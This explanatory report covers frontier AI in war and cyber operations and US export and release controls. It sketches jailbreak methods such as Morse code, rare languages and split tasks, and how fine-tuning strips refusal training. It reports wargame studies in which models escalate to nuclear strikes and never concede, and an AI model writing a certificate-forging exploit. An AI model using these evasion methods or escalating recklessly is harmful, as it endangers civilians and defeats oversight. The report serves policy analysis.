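# Frontier AI in War and Disinformation, and the Case Governments Make for Controlling It

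## What are frontier models, and what can a government control?

A frontier model is a general-purpose artificial intelligence (AI) model whose capabilities are at or near the best available at the time. "General-purpose" means that one model can draft a letter, translate a phone call, write software and operate a computer, whereas older AI systems each did one job. A handful of companies build frontier models and sell them to the public, but armed forces, intelligence agencies, criminal hackers and propagandists also use them. Because of this overlap, governments now claim a say over who may use a model and when a company may release it, citing safety and national security. In June 2026, the United States imposed export controls that took two commercial models offline for nearly three weeks.

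The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, uses "frontier AI" for systems that match or exceed the most advanced of the day. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), a critique from the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, calls this a "moving relative benchmark". A law written for "frontier models" therefore covers different products each year unless it fixes a threshold. President Trump's *Executive Order 14409* (2026), signed on 2 June, creates the label "covered frontier model" for a model whose cyber ability passes a classified threshold. The director of the National Security Agency, the main US signals intelligence service, decides which models qualify. The official US category is therefore based on cyber ability alone, rather than the general ability that the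 everyday term covers.

### Weights, and who holds them

Most of what a model can do depends on its weights, the learned numbers that turn an input into an output. During training, a developer runs huge amounts of text and other data through a network of simple connected calculations and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the outputs. Further training on examples and human feedback then shapes how the model behaves. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the cost of developing a leading system from scratch at hundreds of millions of dollars.

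Training a model produces a file. *Google prend la tête, un seul classement ne suffit plus* (Souissi, 2026) lists the recent Chinese model Kimi K3.1 Pro at 1.56 terabytes, which would fit on an ordinary external hard drive. Running the model takes a good deal of specialised hardware, but anyone who has both the file and the hardware can run it and alter it. The usual way to alter it is fine-tuning, a further round of training on new data that costs far less than the original training.

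Most users have only hosted access to a model. The developer keeps the weights on servers it controls, and users send requests over the internet through either a chat application or a programming interface that other software can use. Some developers also let customers fine-tune a hosted model. In each case, every request passes through the developer's servers, so the developer can refuse or record it, and can quickly change the model or switch it off.

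In an open-weight release, the developer publishes the model's weights for anyone to download. People often call such models "open source", though most developers hold back the training code and the data. A hospital can run an open-weight model on its own machines and keep patient records there, a small team can adapt it to a language that large companies neglect, and researchers can study the inside of the model, which hosted access seldom allows. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) describes these benefits in detail. It also acknowledges that the developer gives up the power to choose who gets access, to watch what they do and to take a release back. This acknowledgement is somewhat more credible because one of the two organisations behind the framework, the Chinese company Z.AI, publishes open models itself.

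A company can release a closed model's weights whenever it likes, but it cannot undo the release. Websites that host the file can take it down, which will stop some casual users, but anyone who saved a copy still has it and can pass it on. The developer also cannot fix a fault for every user at once, as it could with a hosted model. It can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

Weights can also be stolen. A thief would have the strongest closed models without a company's legal or commercial reasons for restraint. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* reported no known cases that had been confirmed and publicly documented as of December 2025, but it also cited research suggesting that AI data centres may not withstand the best-equipped attackers, which in practice means states.

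### Safeguards and jailbreaks

Safeguards are the training, filters and monitoring meant to stop a hosted model from helping with harmful tasks. Developers combine several of them because they expect each one to fail sometimes, an approach usually called "defence in depth".

The developer first trains the model to decline dangerous requests by rewarding it when it does, then collects prompts that got past this training and trains the model on those too. Smaller AI systems called classifiers check the conversation as it happens and block requests or answers that look harmful. The developer also monitors past conversations for patterns of misuse and can close the accounts behind them.

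Setting a classifier to catch more harmful requests can also make it block more innocent ones. Anthropic explains in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it deliberately set the classifiers on Claude Fable 5, its flagship public model in June 2026, to block some requests that were probably innocent. This created a wide safety margin, so harmful requests were less likely to get through. Blocked requests went to an older model instead. Programmers doing routine work met refusals as a result, and Anthropic widened the margin for this model knowing that it would annoy them.

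A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. People have written harmful requests in Morse code, translated them into languages scarce in the training data, and split a dangerous task into harmless-looking pieces across several conversations. Many leading models now resist most of these tricks, but attackers keep finding new ones. In November 2025, the second update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) summarised tests in which sophisticated attackers got through about half the time when they had ten attempts. That figure is a year old and developers have tightened their safeguards since, but Anthropic thinks it is "probably impossible" to make any model fully resistant to jailbreaks.

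Jailbreaks differ a great deal in what they unlock. Anthropic separates minor jailbreaks, which only reach into the safety margin, from narrow harmful ones, which unlock one dangerous behaviour, and universal ones, which unlock a whole class of them. The company had an interest in making these distinctions, since it was arguing at the time that every jailbreak reported so far in Fable 5 was minor. They still matter for policy, because a report that someone has jailbroken a model may mean that a stranger can now get help with a whole range of attacks, or only that the model checked some code it would not normally check.

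Open-weight release undoes most of these safeguards. Refusal training remains in the weights, but anyone with the skill can fine-tune it away, and Tse and colleagues note that even fine-tuning for harmless purposes sometimes weakens it. Classifiers and monitoring run separately on the developer's servers, so someone who runs a downloaded model locally has neither unless they install their own.

### One skill, two uses

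A dual-use technology, in ordinary speech, is one with both civilian and military (or harmful) uses. Export law uses the term for a category of goods and technology that may need a licence to be exported. According to the official summary on EUR-Lex, the European Union's 2021 regulation covers items that can serve "both civil and military purposes" and expressly includes software and technology. It also covers items that could help someone design or make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, according to Digital Watch's *Updated EU regulation on dual-use enters into force*.

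AI developers tend to use "dual-use" in a slightly different sense, for technology that can be helpful or harmful rather than civilian or military. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, for example, refers to "dual-use domains such as biology and cybersecurity". A military use can easily be harmless, and civilians can also cause harm. An army that plans fuel deliveries with a chatbot is hardly misusing it, but a gang that writes ransomware with one is.

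Finding a software flaw shows why the uses are so hard to separate. Suppose a programmer who maintains a hospital's payroll system gives a model the code and asks where an intruder could break in. The model finds a place where the program accepts more data than it has room for, and explains what could go wrong. To confirm that the flaw is real, she asks for a short program that triggers it, known as a proof-of-concept exploit. It works, and she repairs the code. A criminal or a military hacking unit with the same code would make the same requests in the same order. Instead of repairing the flaw, they would then use it to attack a hospital that has not yet installed the repair.

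When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model in September 2026, its safeguards allowed the model to review code and write repairs but not to write exploits. Defenders also need exploits to tell real flaws from false alarms, and OpenAI said at launch that it planned to loosen the safeguards through a programme called Daybreak to allow more of this defensive work.

Developers also can't simply remove a model's skill at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes Anthropic's Mythos Preview as a general-purpose language model that is "strikingly capable" at computer security. According to DeepLearning.AI's *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, Anthropic had not trained it on security tasks; the ability grew out of training in coding, reasoning and working autonomously. Removing that ability would presumably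 weaken the model's programming too. Researchers have tried filtering dangerous material out of the training data, which seems to work better on a broad field of knowledge than on a narrow behaviour. They have also tried making finished models "unlearn" a subject, which has proved hard to do robustly.

So developers leave the ability in the model and restrict access to it. In September, Anthropic released a single model sold under two names. Claude Fable 5.1 is for general use and has extra safeguards on biology and cybersecurity, while Claude Mythos 5.1 has a different level of safeguards.

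Safeguards that screen requests can't detect some military uses. A model that can summarize a week of customer complaints on one page can do the same for a week of intercepted messages, and the two requests may look much the same.

### Where a government can step in

A state that wants to limit what people do with these models can act at six points, which roughly follow a model's life cycle.

- Chips. Training a frontier model takes specialised processors in very large numbers, and so does running one for many users. A state can limit who buys them and where they go. Researchers have also proposed mechanisms in the hardware that would check who is running what, though these cannot catch every threat.
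- Training. A state can place duties on the developer while the model is still in the laboratory, such as safety tests or written plans for managing risk. New York and California have both passed laws regulating frontier models, as the law firm Pillsbury noted in June 2026.
- Weights. It can require security against theft, demand a licence before the file leaves the country, or forbid publication.
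- Release. A rule on whether, when or in what form a developer may make a model available is a release control. Executive Order 14409 sets up a voluntary version, under which a developer can give the government a covered frontier model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it. The order expressly disclaims any mandatory licence.
- User access. A rule on who may use a model is an access control. It might admit only vetted organisations, or shut people out by nationality.
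- Terms of use. Developers write contracts that forbid certain uses. A state can require such clauses, and as a customer it can also bargain over the ones that bind its own agencies.

A contract is the weakest of these on its own, since it does not stop anyone who is willing to break it. A developer that hosts its model can at least cut off a customer it catches breaking the terms, but it may never learn of a violation by someone who has downloaded the weights.

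A government is also a customer for frontier models, and its demands for its own access are separate from its controls on everyone else's. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes that Executive Order 14409 treats AI both as a strategic asset and as a means of attack. The order gives the government early access to the strongest models and a role in choosing who gets access next. It also tells officials to help federal agencies, rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get cybersecurity tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. The Center for American Progress reports that the Defense Department has been in a legal and political fight with Anthropic since February 2026, after the company tried to negotiate its contract for work on classified systems.

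One government can thus press a company, in the same year, to offer a model to fewer people and to let the military use its models more freely. The two demands need different justifications. A model's danger in the hands of strangers may be a good reason to keep it from them, but the abilities that make it dangerous also make it attractive to an intelligence service, and the danger alone does not determine what the service should be allowed to do with it.

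### Who makes the strongest models

As of December 2026, the strongest models come from three American companies: Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Which one leads depends on the week and the measure. In the first week of November, Souissi reported that Google's Gemini 4 Carbon was one point ahead of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index. Later that month, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had taken second place on the index with the release of its GPT-6.2 models. On Arena, where people vote on answers without knowing which model wrote them, Google held the top three places in the week to 22 November and Anthropic's newer Claude Fable 5.2 came seventh, according to IT之家's *AI大模型周榜* (2026), a Chinese digest of the rankings. Meta was fourth, and no Chinese model made the top twenty. Chinese companies are strongest in open-weight models, where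 Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro leads. Epoch AI, a research group, finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January.

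## What do armed forces use these models for, and how reliable are they?

Armed forces use frontier models mainly for text work, such as summarising intelligence reports, searching databases, and drafting plans and paperwork. Other kinds of AI, some nearly a decade old, identify vehicles and people in drone video. A program that mistakes a tractor for a missile launcher needs a different check from a chatbot that leaves a caveat out of a summary, though news coverage often groups both under "AI targeting".

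### One target, from sighting to strike

The "kill chain" is soldiers' term for the sequence from spotting a target to checking the damage. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine's *What is the kill chain* divides it into six steps: find, fix (get the target's exact coordinates and confirm what it is), track, target (choose the weapon), engage and assess. Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026), following The Economist's Shashank Joshi, describes the office work that supports these steps at a large American headquarters. A commander asks for options. An intelligence directorate builds a database of thousands of possible targets, along with "no strike" lists of places such as schools. A "weaponeer" matches targets to munitions, a lawyer advises on the consequences, and planners turn the result into orders for aircrews.

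Suppose a mobile missile launcher is parked beside a warehouse. A drone films it, and a listening post picks up its crew's radio. Most of the AI used at this collection stage is image recognition, which engineers call computer vision. Developers train it on labelled pictures until it can mark likely launchers, tanks or people in new video. Ukraine's ministry gives its developers 5 million labelled frames from real missions to train on.

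An analyst now has a marked launcher, some intercepted calls and an old database entry on the warehouse. A language model can summarize these in a page. In the clearest account of a language model's use in American targeting, Vision of Humanity, a website of the Institute for Economics and Peace, says the military integrated Anthropic's Claude into its Maven Smart System to put intelligence reports into plain language for officers and analysts. The danger is that the model drops or invents a detail, such as the age of the database entry.

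Next, someone nominates the launcher by adding it to the list of proposed targets, with coordinates and reasons. Maven helps by cross-referencing military databases with open sources, which might include social media posts about enemy positions. Claude's part in this is less clear. Defense One describes it as a sophisticated interface that helps an operator coordinate Maven's other modules and does not itself recommend targets. The author inferred some of this from the fact that Maven's main functions are older than any language model. Craig Jones, who lectures on war and conflict at Newcastle University, told the Guardian that "the AI machine is making recommendations for what to target", a remark that Fortune (2026) repeated. Both accounts can be right if Jones meant Maven as a whole.

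The weaponeer then picks a munition, the lawyer gives an opinion, and an officer either authorises the strike or passes the file up for further approval. Pentagon policy requires humans to select every target. A model's summary can still influence the decision if the lawyer reads it instead of the reports behind it.

None of these accounts describes a language model taking part in releasing the weapon. After the strike, analysts compare new images with old ones to see what is left of the launcher. Maven has modules for this step too, and they also predate language models, although a language model could easily write up the result.

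Heidy Khlaaf, a chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, worries about how the steps combine. In Democracy Now!'s *Anatomy of an AI Kill Chain*, she described different algorithms "chained together", each with its own flaws and each feeding the next. If three systems in a row are each right 95% of the time, and their errors are independent, all three are right only about 86% of the time. People who have time to check between the steps will catch some of those errors.

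### Plans, ammunition and paperwork

CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University, argues that commanders also need AI for more routine problems. It examined two in detail, supplying ammunition to artillery units and scheduling daily air sorties. Deliberate planning for those sorties has followed a 72-hour timeline for decades, and CSET thinks suitable tools would let the military revisit it. These uses are only proposals. The main obstacle CSET found was the data rather than the software. Individual units hold much of the information, often in PowerPoint slides or spreadsheets that no other unit uses.

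Adoption has been faster in office work. The Pentagon runs a platform called GenAI.mil that offers commercial models to its staff. To Vima, a Greek news site that carried the Wall Street Journal's reporting, said the platform had some three million users and that OpenAI had recently joined Google's Gemini on it. That is roughly the department's entire workforce, including civilians, so the figure probably counts people who have access rather than people who log in. OpenAI and the Defense Department both said that staff would use a custom version of ChatGPT to analyse documents, generate reports and support research. Most uses closer to combat have not been publicly confirmed by both supplier and customer in this way.

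Bloomberg reported in July 2023 that the Pentagon was testing five language models on planning for a simulated conflict, and an Air Force colonel on the team said the military could deploy one "in the very near term". *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) cites those tests as part of the motivation for its experiments. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) describes a hypothetical everyday use, in which a staff officer at US European Command gives a model data on recent Russian troop movements and asks it for ways to deter an attack.

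### What is on the record

#### The United States

Maven is the best documented of the military systems, because there are contracts for it and officials discuss it by name. It began as Project Maven, a Pentagon effort with Google to search drone video using software. Google withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and the data company Palantir took over the work. In September 2024 Palantir announced an Army research contract to improve the system, worth up to nearly $100 million over five years.

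CSET reports that 20 people in the Army's XVIII Airborne Corps used Maven to do the targeting work that had taken 2,000 people in 2003. This often-quoted figure is several years old, so it is at best weak evidence about language models, and it measures staffing, not accuracy.

The Pentagon has since committed further to Maven. In March 2026 the deputy defense secretary, Steve Feinberg, ordered it moved to the department's central AI office, which should allow steadier funding. By September the department's AI chief was crediting Maven with replacing "six, eight, ten" older data-analysis systems, according to *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). In November the AI office renamed itself the Super Intelligence Office, Newsroom America reported, citing the department's announcement. NATO bought its own version of Maven in 2025.

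The evidence that the US military used Claude in the operation that captured Nicolás Maduro, the Venezuelan president, on 3 January 2026 comes from anonymous sources cited in a Wall Street Journal article, which To Vima carried. They said the military had used the model through Anthropic's partnership with Palantir. Anthropic would not comment on whether Claude had been used in any specific operation, and the Defense Department declined to comment. The article does not say what Claude did. It notes only that such tools can do anything from summarising documents to controlling drones, so Claude's role could have been anything from condensing background reading for a planner to something much closer to the bombing of Caracas that night.

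The US military has confirmed using AI in the war on Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, but not which models it used. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said in a video that AI tools were sifting vast amounts of data for his forces and turning hours or days of work into seconds. He added that humans "will always make final decisions on what to shoot". DefenseScoop's *Centcom commander touts use of AI in fight against Iran* notes that he named no system. Press reports that his command used Maven and Claude appeared while the Pentagon was fighting Anthropic over the company's terms of use. Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026) said it was unclear how, and how much, the military was using Maven and other AI tools.

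The pace of the campaign is better documented. By Cooper's own account, cited in a commentary for the British defence think tank RUSI, US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. They had hit more than 5,500 by the twelfth day.

One of the American missiles killed 175 people at a girls' school in Minab. According to the Pentagon's preliminary investigation, reported by the New York Times and cited by Defense One, the building had once belonged to the Iranian base next door but was fenced off from it sometime between 2013 and 2016. The Defense Intelligence Agency apparently missed the change. Defense One concludes that the military was targeting faster than it could verify targets. This may well be true, but the investigation found an outdated database entry, which a slow process can also miss. In 1999 American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade after the CIA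 used outdated maps to locate a different building. Nothing in the Minab findings ties a language model to the choice of the school.

#### Israel, Ukraine and China

Israel's best-known targeting systems are not language models. Yuval Abraham's investigation *Lavender* (2024), in the Israeli-Palestinian magazine +972, drew on six unnamed intelligence officers, who described a program that scored residents of Gaza on how likely they were to be militants. They said they often spent about 20 seconds on each name before approving a strike, even though the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases. The army denied using AI to identify people as terrorists and called the system a database for cross-checking intelligence. CENJOWS (2026), an Indian military think tank that matches Israel's tools to the six steps of the kill chain, describes their effectiveness as "claimed". Israel also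 seems to want a language model. In March 2025 the Guardian and +972 reported, mostly from unnamed sources, that its signals intelligence unit was training one on intercepted Arabic conversations.

Ukraine publishes far more, but the figures come from its own ministry, which has weapons programmes to promote. An image-recognition platform called Avengers runs inside DELTA, the country's main combat software, and processes more than 100,000 video streams a month. Coordinating a fire mission by hand used to take 15 to 20 minutes or longer. The ministry's main claim is that AI shortens each step without replacing any of them, and it says AI saves analysts who search imagery up to 90% of their time. A human still makes the final decision to engage. Chatham House says both Ukraine and Russia use AI to process data and select targets.

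Most of the public evidence on China comes from procurement notices. Reuters reported in October 2025 that about a dozen tenders from People's Liberation Army bodies that year had mentioned models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of open-weight models. Tenders are good evidence of what a buyer wants, but they don't show whether a system was delivered or works.

### Errors in the field

Armed forces publish very little about how often their systems are wrong. Ukraine's ministry says Avengers identifies 70% of enemy equipment in real time. This detection rate implies that the software misses about three in ten pieces of equipment. A reviewer would most need to know how often it raises false alarms, such as marking a tractor as a launcher, but the detection rate doesn't measure that.

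A US strike in Syria gives some idea of what can go wrong. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Maven's computer vision detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), an investigation for the monitoring group Airwars, reports that the attack killed two of the three men inside and that the survivor, Barakat, lost an arm. Barakat says they were farm workers on their way home from an olive press. The US military rejected his claim.

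If Barakat is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle. The fatal mistake was about who was in it, which no object detector can determine. Better image recognition might have found the car sooner, but it would not have prevented that mistake.

In February 2024 Schuyler Moore, Central Command's chief technology officer, told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify targets that US aircraft had hit in Iraq. This was the first public statement linking Maven to individual strikes. Local reports put civilian deaths at up to three. The Pentagon later admitted one civilian casualty, whom Airwars identified as a 20-year-old student.

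Shabibi also looked at Somalia, where Maven arrived in December 2017, and found that civilian harm had gone up, with no sign that the software had reduced it. This gives reason to doubt the promise of cleaner war, but it can't establish much about cause, because the number of strikes that used Maven's algorithms is still classified and many other things about a bombing campaign can change at the same time.

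### Language models in simulated crises

Researchers have tested language models much more openly, mostly by giving them a crisis to manage. Rivera and colleagues set the pattern by having eight copies of one model play the leaders of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. Each day the copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack, and another model summarised the consequences at the end of the day. The team tested five models in three opening situations (peace, an invasion and a cyberattack) and ran each combination ten times.

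All five models escalated in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. The five included GPT-4 and Claude 2, both long out of date, and a raw version of GPT-4 without the usual training in following instructions and avoiding harm. The study matters today mostly because many later studies borrowed its design.

Wargames without human players cannot show whether people would have done better, so *Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same simulated crisis near Taiwan. Of 21 possible actions, GPT-3.5 chose 16 about as often as the experts did, GPT-4 chose ten and GPT-4o nine. On the rest, the models could be more aggressive, depending on the version and the instructions. They were also poor at imitating people. Describing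 the players as pacifists or as aggressive sociopaths made no significant difference, and the simulated team discussions maintained what the paper calls "a farcical harmony".

#### Twenty-one nuclear crises

In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear-armed rivals in 21 games totalling 329 turns. Each turn, both sides assessed the situation, forecast the opponent's move, and then simultaneously chose a public signal and a private action, which did not have to match. The program occasionally replaced a chosen action with a more drastic one to simulate an accident, and only the side whose action was replaced was told.

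Tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield, were used in 95% of the games. All-out nuclear war occurred three times. In two of those cases, GPT-5.2 had chosen a less severe action, and the accident rule escalated it to all-out war. Only Gemini chose all-out war deliberately. No model ever chose any of the eight options for conceding, which ranged from a minimal concession to complete surrender.

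GPT-5.2 behaved very differently under time pressure. In open-ended games, it rarely used nuclear weapons and lost every match against the other two models. When the scenario set a deadline, it crossed the nuclear threshold in every game and won 75% of them. Payne concedes that the deadlines were tied to particular scenarios, so the effect might not be due to time alone. Each model also filled only 14 seats in the tournament, so one game shifts its percentages by about seven points.

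#### Asking the same question five times

*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) tests models on many short scenarios rather than a few detailed ones. The researchers came from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that has worked on language-model systems for the US military. Two international relations scholars wrote 151 scenarios, which the team turned into 9,514 prompts by swapping in different countries and adding sentences that raised the stakes. The team put each prompt to eight models five times and collected about 380,000 answers.

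Every model recommended using a nuclear weapon in fewer than 2% of its answers to the crisis scenarios. Nuclear threats were much more common, at 8% to 22% depending on the model. These results don't necessarily contradict Payne's, because the two studies count different things. Jensen and colleagues counted single answers to a multiple-choice question, while Payne counted whole games, in which a model had many turns to use a nuclear weapon and an opponent who kept provoking it. A model that seldom recommends a nuclear strike when asked once may still choose one by the fifteenth turn of a war it is losing.

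The researchers' more useful finding is that the models were inconsistent. A model's five answers to the same crisis prompt all agreed only 43% of the time. On 24% of the prompts, the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others, and for DeepSeek's model the figure was 42%. The researchers had shuffled the order of the options between runs, which should not affect the advice. Consistency did not guarantee restraint, since Gemini was the most consistent of the eight models and also chose nuclear use most often.

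The models also gave different advice to different countries in otherwise identical situations. They picked a nuclear threat or strike 31% of the time when advising North Korea and about 10% of the time when advising the United States. Jensen and colleagues decline to call this bias because some states do threaten to use nuclear weapons early, and a good adviser would take that into account.

#### A change of language

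*Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) tested nine models in the last round of a game against a country without nuclear weapons, with 30 runs for each combination of model, language and situation. When it was already winning comfortably, Claude Sonnet 4.6 launched a nuclear strike in 40% of the English runs and in none of the Japanese ones. The language of the reasoning seemed to matter more than the language of the question. The model launched in 93% of runs when the English prompt also told it to write out all its analysis in English, and in 37% when the same prompt told it to do the analysis in Japanese.

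Touchent deliberately set up the game to favor launching. Launching always won at no risk, the prompt told the model that its leaders expected a win, and nothing in it mentioned civilians. Five of the nine models launched nearly every time in any language. We can therefore learn almost nothing about real crises from the launch rates. The jump from 40% to 93% is harder to dismiss, because it was caused by adding one sentence that had nothing to do with war.

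### Do these games tell a commander anything?

Elbaum and Panter think the alarm is premature. They reran part of the experiment by Rivera and colleagues with a small open-weight model, Mistral 7B, and changed only what an ordinary user could change. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's output is, cut the average escalation score by up to 48%. Asking the model to consider ways to de-escalate before it acted cut the score by 57%, from 6.37 to 2.76. Giving it a short summary of research on escalation cut the score by only 8%. They argue that the earlier studies mostly measured careless prompting if fifty words of instructions can reduce escalation this much.

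A broader objection is that the models in these games play heads of state, a job no armed force has proposed giving them. Payne acknowledges this and calls his own scenarios "deliberately artificial". Real advice passes through staff officers who know things the model doesn't and can tell it to try again. The multiple-choice format also distorts the results. When Jensen and colleagues added "none of the above" to a sample of their arms control questions, the models chose it 14 times out of 24, and each time they proposed cooperation with conditions attached, which the original options had left out.

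These are good reasons not to read the games as forecasts. Payne's results don't show that a model in a headquarters would choose nuclear war in 95% of crises. The tested models are also older than the ones on sale in December 2026, and the games measure escalation, whereas most military uses involve facts and targets. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), however, extends the same kind of simulation to legal risk and moral harm.

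Even if the objection is right, the models' recommendations are still unstable. A planner who asks for courses of action uses a model much as Jensen and colleagues did, by posing a situation and asking for a recommendation. But the planner will normally ask only once, and so cannot know whether the model would give the same answer five times out of five or one time out of five. Elbaum and Panter's own results support this concern. They show that a few words can make a model less aggressive, which suggests that a few words could also make it more aggressive. Their evidence comes from one small model and ten runs per treatment, and their scoring did not check whether the less aggressive nations got what they wanted. It would help planners to ask several times, vary the wording, and distrust any recommendation that changes.

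### The person who checks

Every deployment described above keeps a human in charge of the final decision. David Deptula, a retired Air Force general, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the kill chain and AI that controls it. In the same article, Joseph Votel, a former head of Central Command, backed using AI in target selection because it can process huge amounts of data much faster than people can. But Rivera and colleagues argue that a system meant only to advise can end up in control without anyone deciding that it should. Officers who face more information than they can absorb may come to rely on the machine's advice and carry it out with little thought, which effectively leaves the machine "in charge of decision-making".

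Psychologists call the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion "automation bias", and they were studying it long before chatbots. In *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick gave volunteers a simulated flight task. Some had a very reliable but imperfect computer aid that watched the instruments and recommended actions. The volunteers without the aid did better at monitoring. Those with it missed events it failed to flag and followed its wrong recommendations, even when their training and other, fully reliable instruments contradicted it.

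*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2024) studied automation bias in a setting closer to war, using an identification task with 9,000 adults in nine countries. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among people who knew a lot. This suggests that a short introductory course could be worse than no training, although the participants were members of the public answering a survey, not targeting officers.

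The Taiwan game's scenario included a new AI-enabled weapon, and Lamparth and colleagues told some of the expert teams that it was highly accurate and others that it was not. The difference had no significant effect on what the experts recommended. They were setting general rules for the weapon, not judging individual suggestions from it, so this is not automation bias as such. It is still a little worrying that people with military and intelligence backgrounds did not respond to the error rate they were given.

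#### A worked example

In a hypothetical headquarters, 20 reviewers each spend a 12-hour day checking nominations, which gives them 14,400 minutes in total. Suppose that 5% of the nominations are wrong and that the reviewers catch 90% of those errors.

| Nominations a day | Wrong ones reaching reviewers | Minutes per review | Wrong ones approved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 144 | 0.5 |
| 400 | 20 | 36 | 2 |
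| 1,000 | 50 | 14.4 | 5 |

The pace in the last row is conceivable. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in Iran in a single day, though those were strikes rather than nominations, and planners had prepared many of them in advance. Fourteen minutes may be plenty of time to review a tank in an open field, but it is a short time to establish whether a walled building is still part of a military base. If each file needs both an analyst and a lawyer, the time halves to about seven minutes.

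The table is also too optimistic, because it assumes that reviewers are just as accurate with a tenth of the time. If haste and automation bias lower their catch rate to 60%, they approve 20 wrong targets a day instead of five. A more accurate machine helps, but perhaps less than one would hope. If its error rate falls from 5% to 1% and reviewers still catch only 60% of errors, four wrong targets get through each day. That is a slightly smaller share of nominations than in the slow process in the first row, but eight times as many wrong strikes.

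The officers who spoke to Abraham described a practice well beyond the last row of the table. A person who spends 20 seconds on each name can approve 180 an hour, and if 10% are wrong, that is 18 mistakes an hour.

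## What can they do in cyber operations?

Frontier models can find serious flaws in widely used software, write programs that exploit them, and take over a test network without human help. Their cyber abilities did more than any others to bring about the American controls of 2026. According to the Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026), Anthropic's release of Mythos was part of the motivation for Executive Order 14409. The export controls that followed ten days later also began with a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify software flaws.

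Cyber ability is probably also well suited to control for practical reasons. Testers can put a model on a practice network and see whether it takes over, but nobody has an equally clear test of whether a model's intelligence summary would mislead an officer. One flaw in a common program exposes everyone who runs it, so a few attackers can do a great deal of harm. Delay also helps because it gives software makers time to fix flaws.

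### From a flaw to an attack or a repair

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets an outsider do something the software should prevent, such as reading other customers' records. Attackers and defenders do the same work to find one and prove it with a crude exploit, as in the payroll example, and differ only in what they do next.

An attacker needs an exploit that works reliably on someone else's machine. One exploit rarely gives control of a whole organisation, so attackers usually combine several and move from computer to computer until they reach their target. A defender instead reports the flaw to the software's maintainers, who write a repair, called a patch, and check that it doesn't break anything else. After they publish the patch, every user has to install it.

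A "zero-day" is a flaw that the software's maintainers don't yet know about, so called because they have had zero days to fix it. By convention, whoever finds one keeps the details private for 90 days or, if a patch arrives within that time, until about 45 days after the patch. The delay after a patch gives users time to install it before attackers can use the published details.

Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 separate requests by these stages. Anthropic considers a search for vulnerabilities ambiguous and a request to build a chain of exploits clearly harmful, but the classifiers block both.

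### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but did not release it to the public. Under a programme called Project Glasswing, it gave the model to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software, so they could fix their products before attackers had similar tools. In *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*, the independent developer Willison (2026) thought the restriction was justified.

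By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them high or critical, and thought the model raised fewer false alarms than human testers. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an earlier Claude model.

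Anthropic reported that in its own scan of over 1,000 open-source projects, the model flagged 23,019 possible vulnerabilities and rated 6,202 of them high or critical. By May, reviewers, mostly from six independent security firms, had checked 1,752 of the 6,202. They confirmed that 1,587 (90.6%) were real and that 1,094 (62.4%) were high or critical. The model had therefore overrated about three in ten of the real vulnerabilities.

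One of the flaws was in wolfSSL, a cryptography library that billions of devices use. Mythos Preview wrote an exploit that would have let an attacker forge the certificates that websites use to prove their identity, and so run a fake bank site that looked genuine. The maintainers have since patched the flaw.

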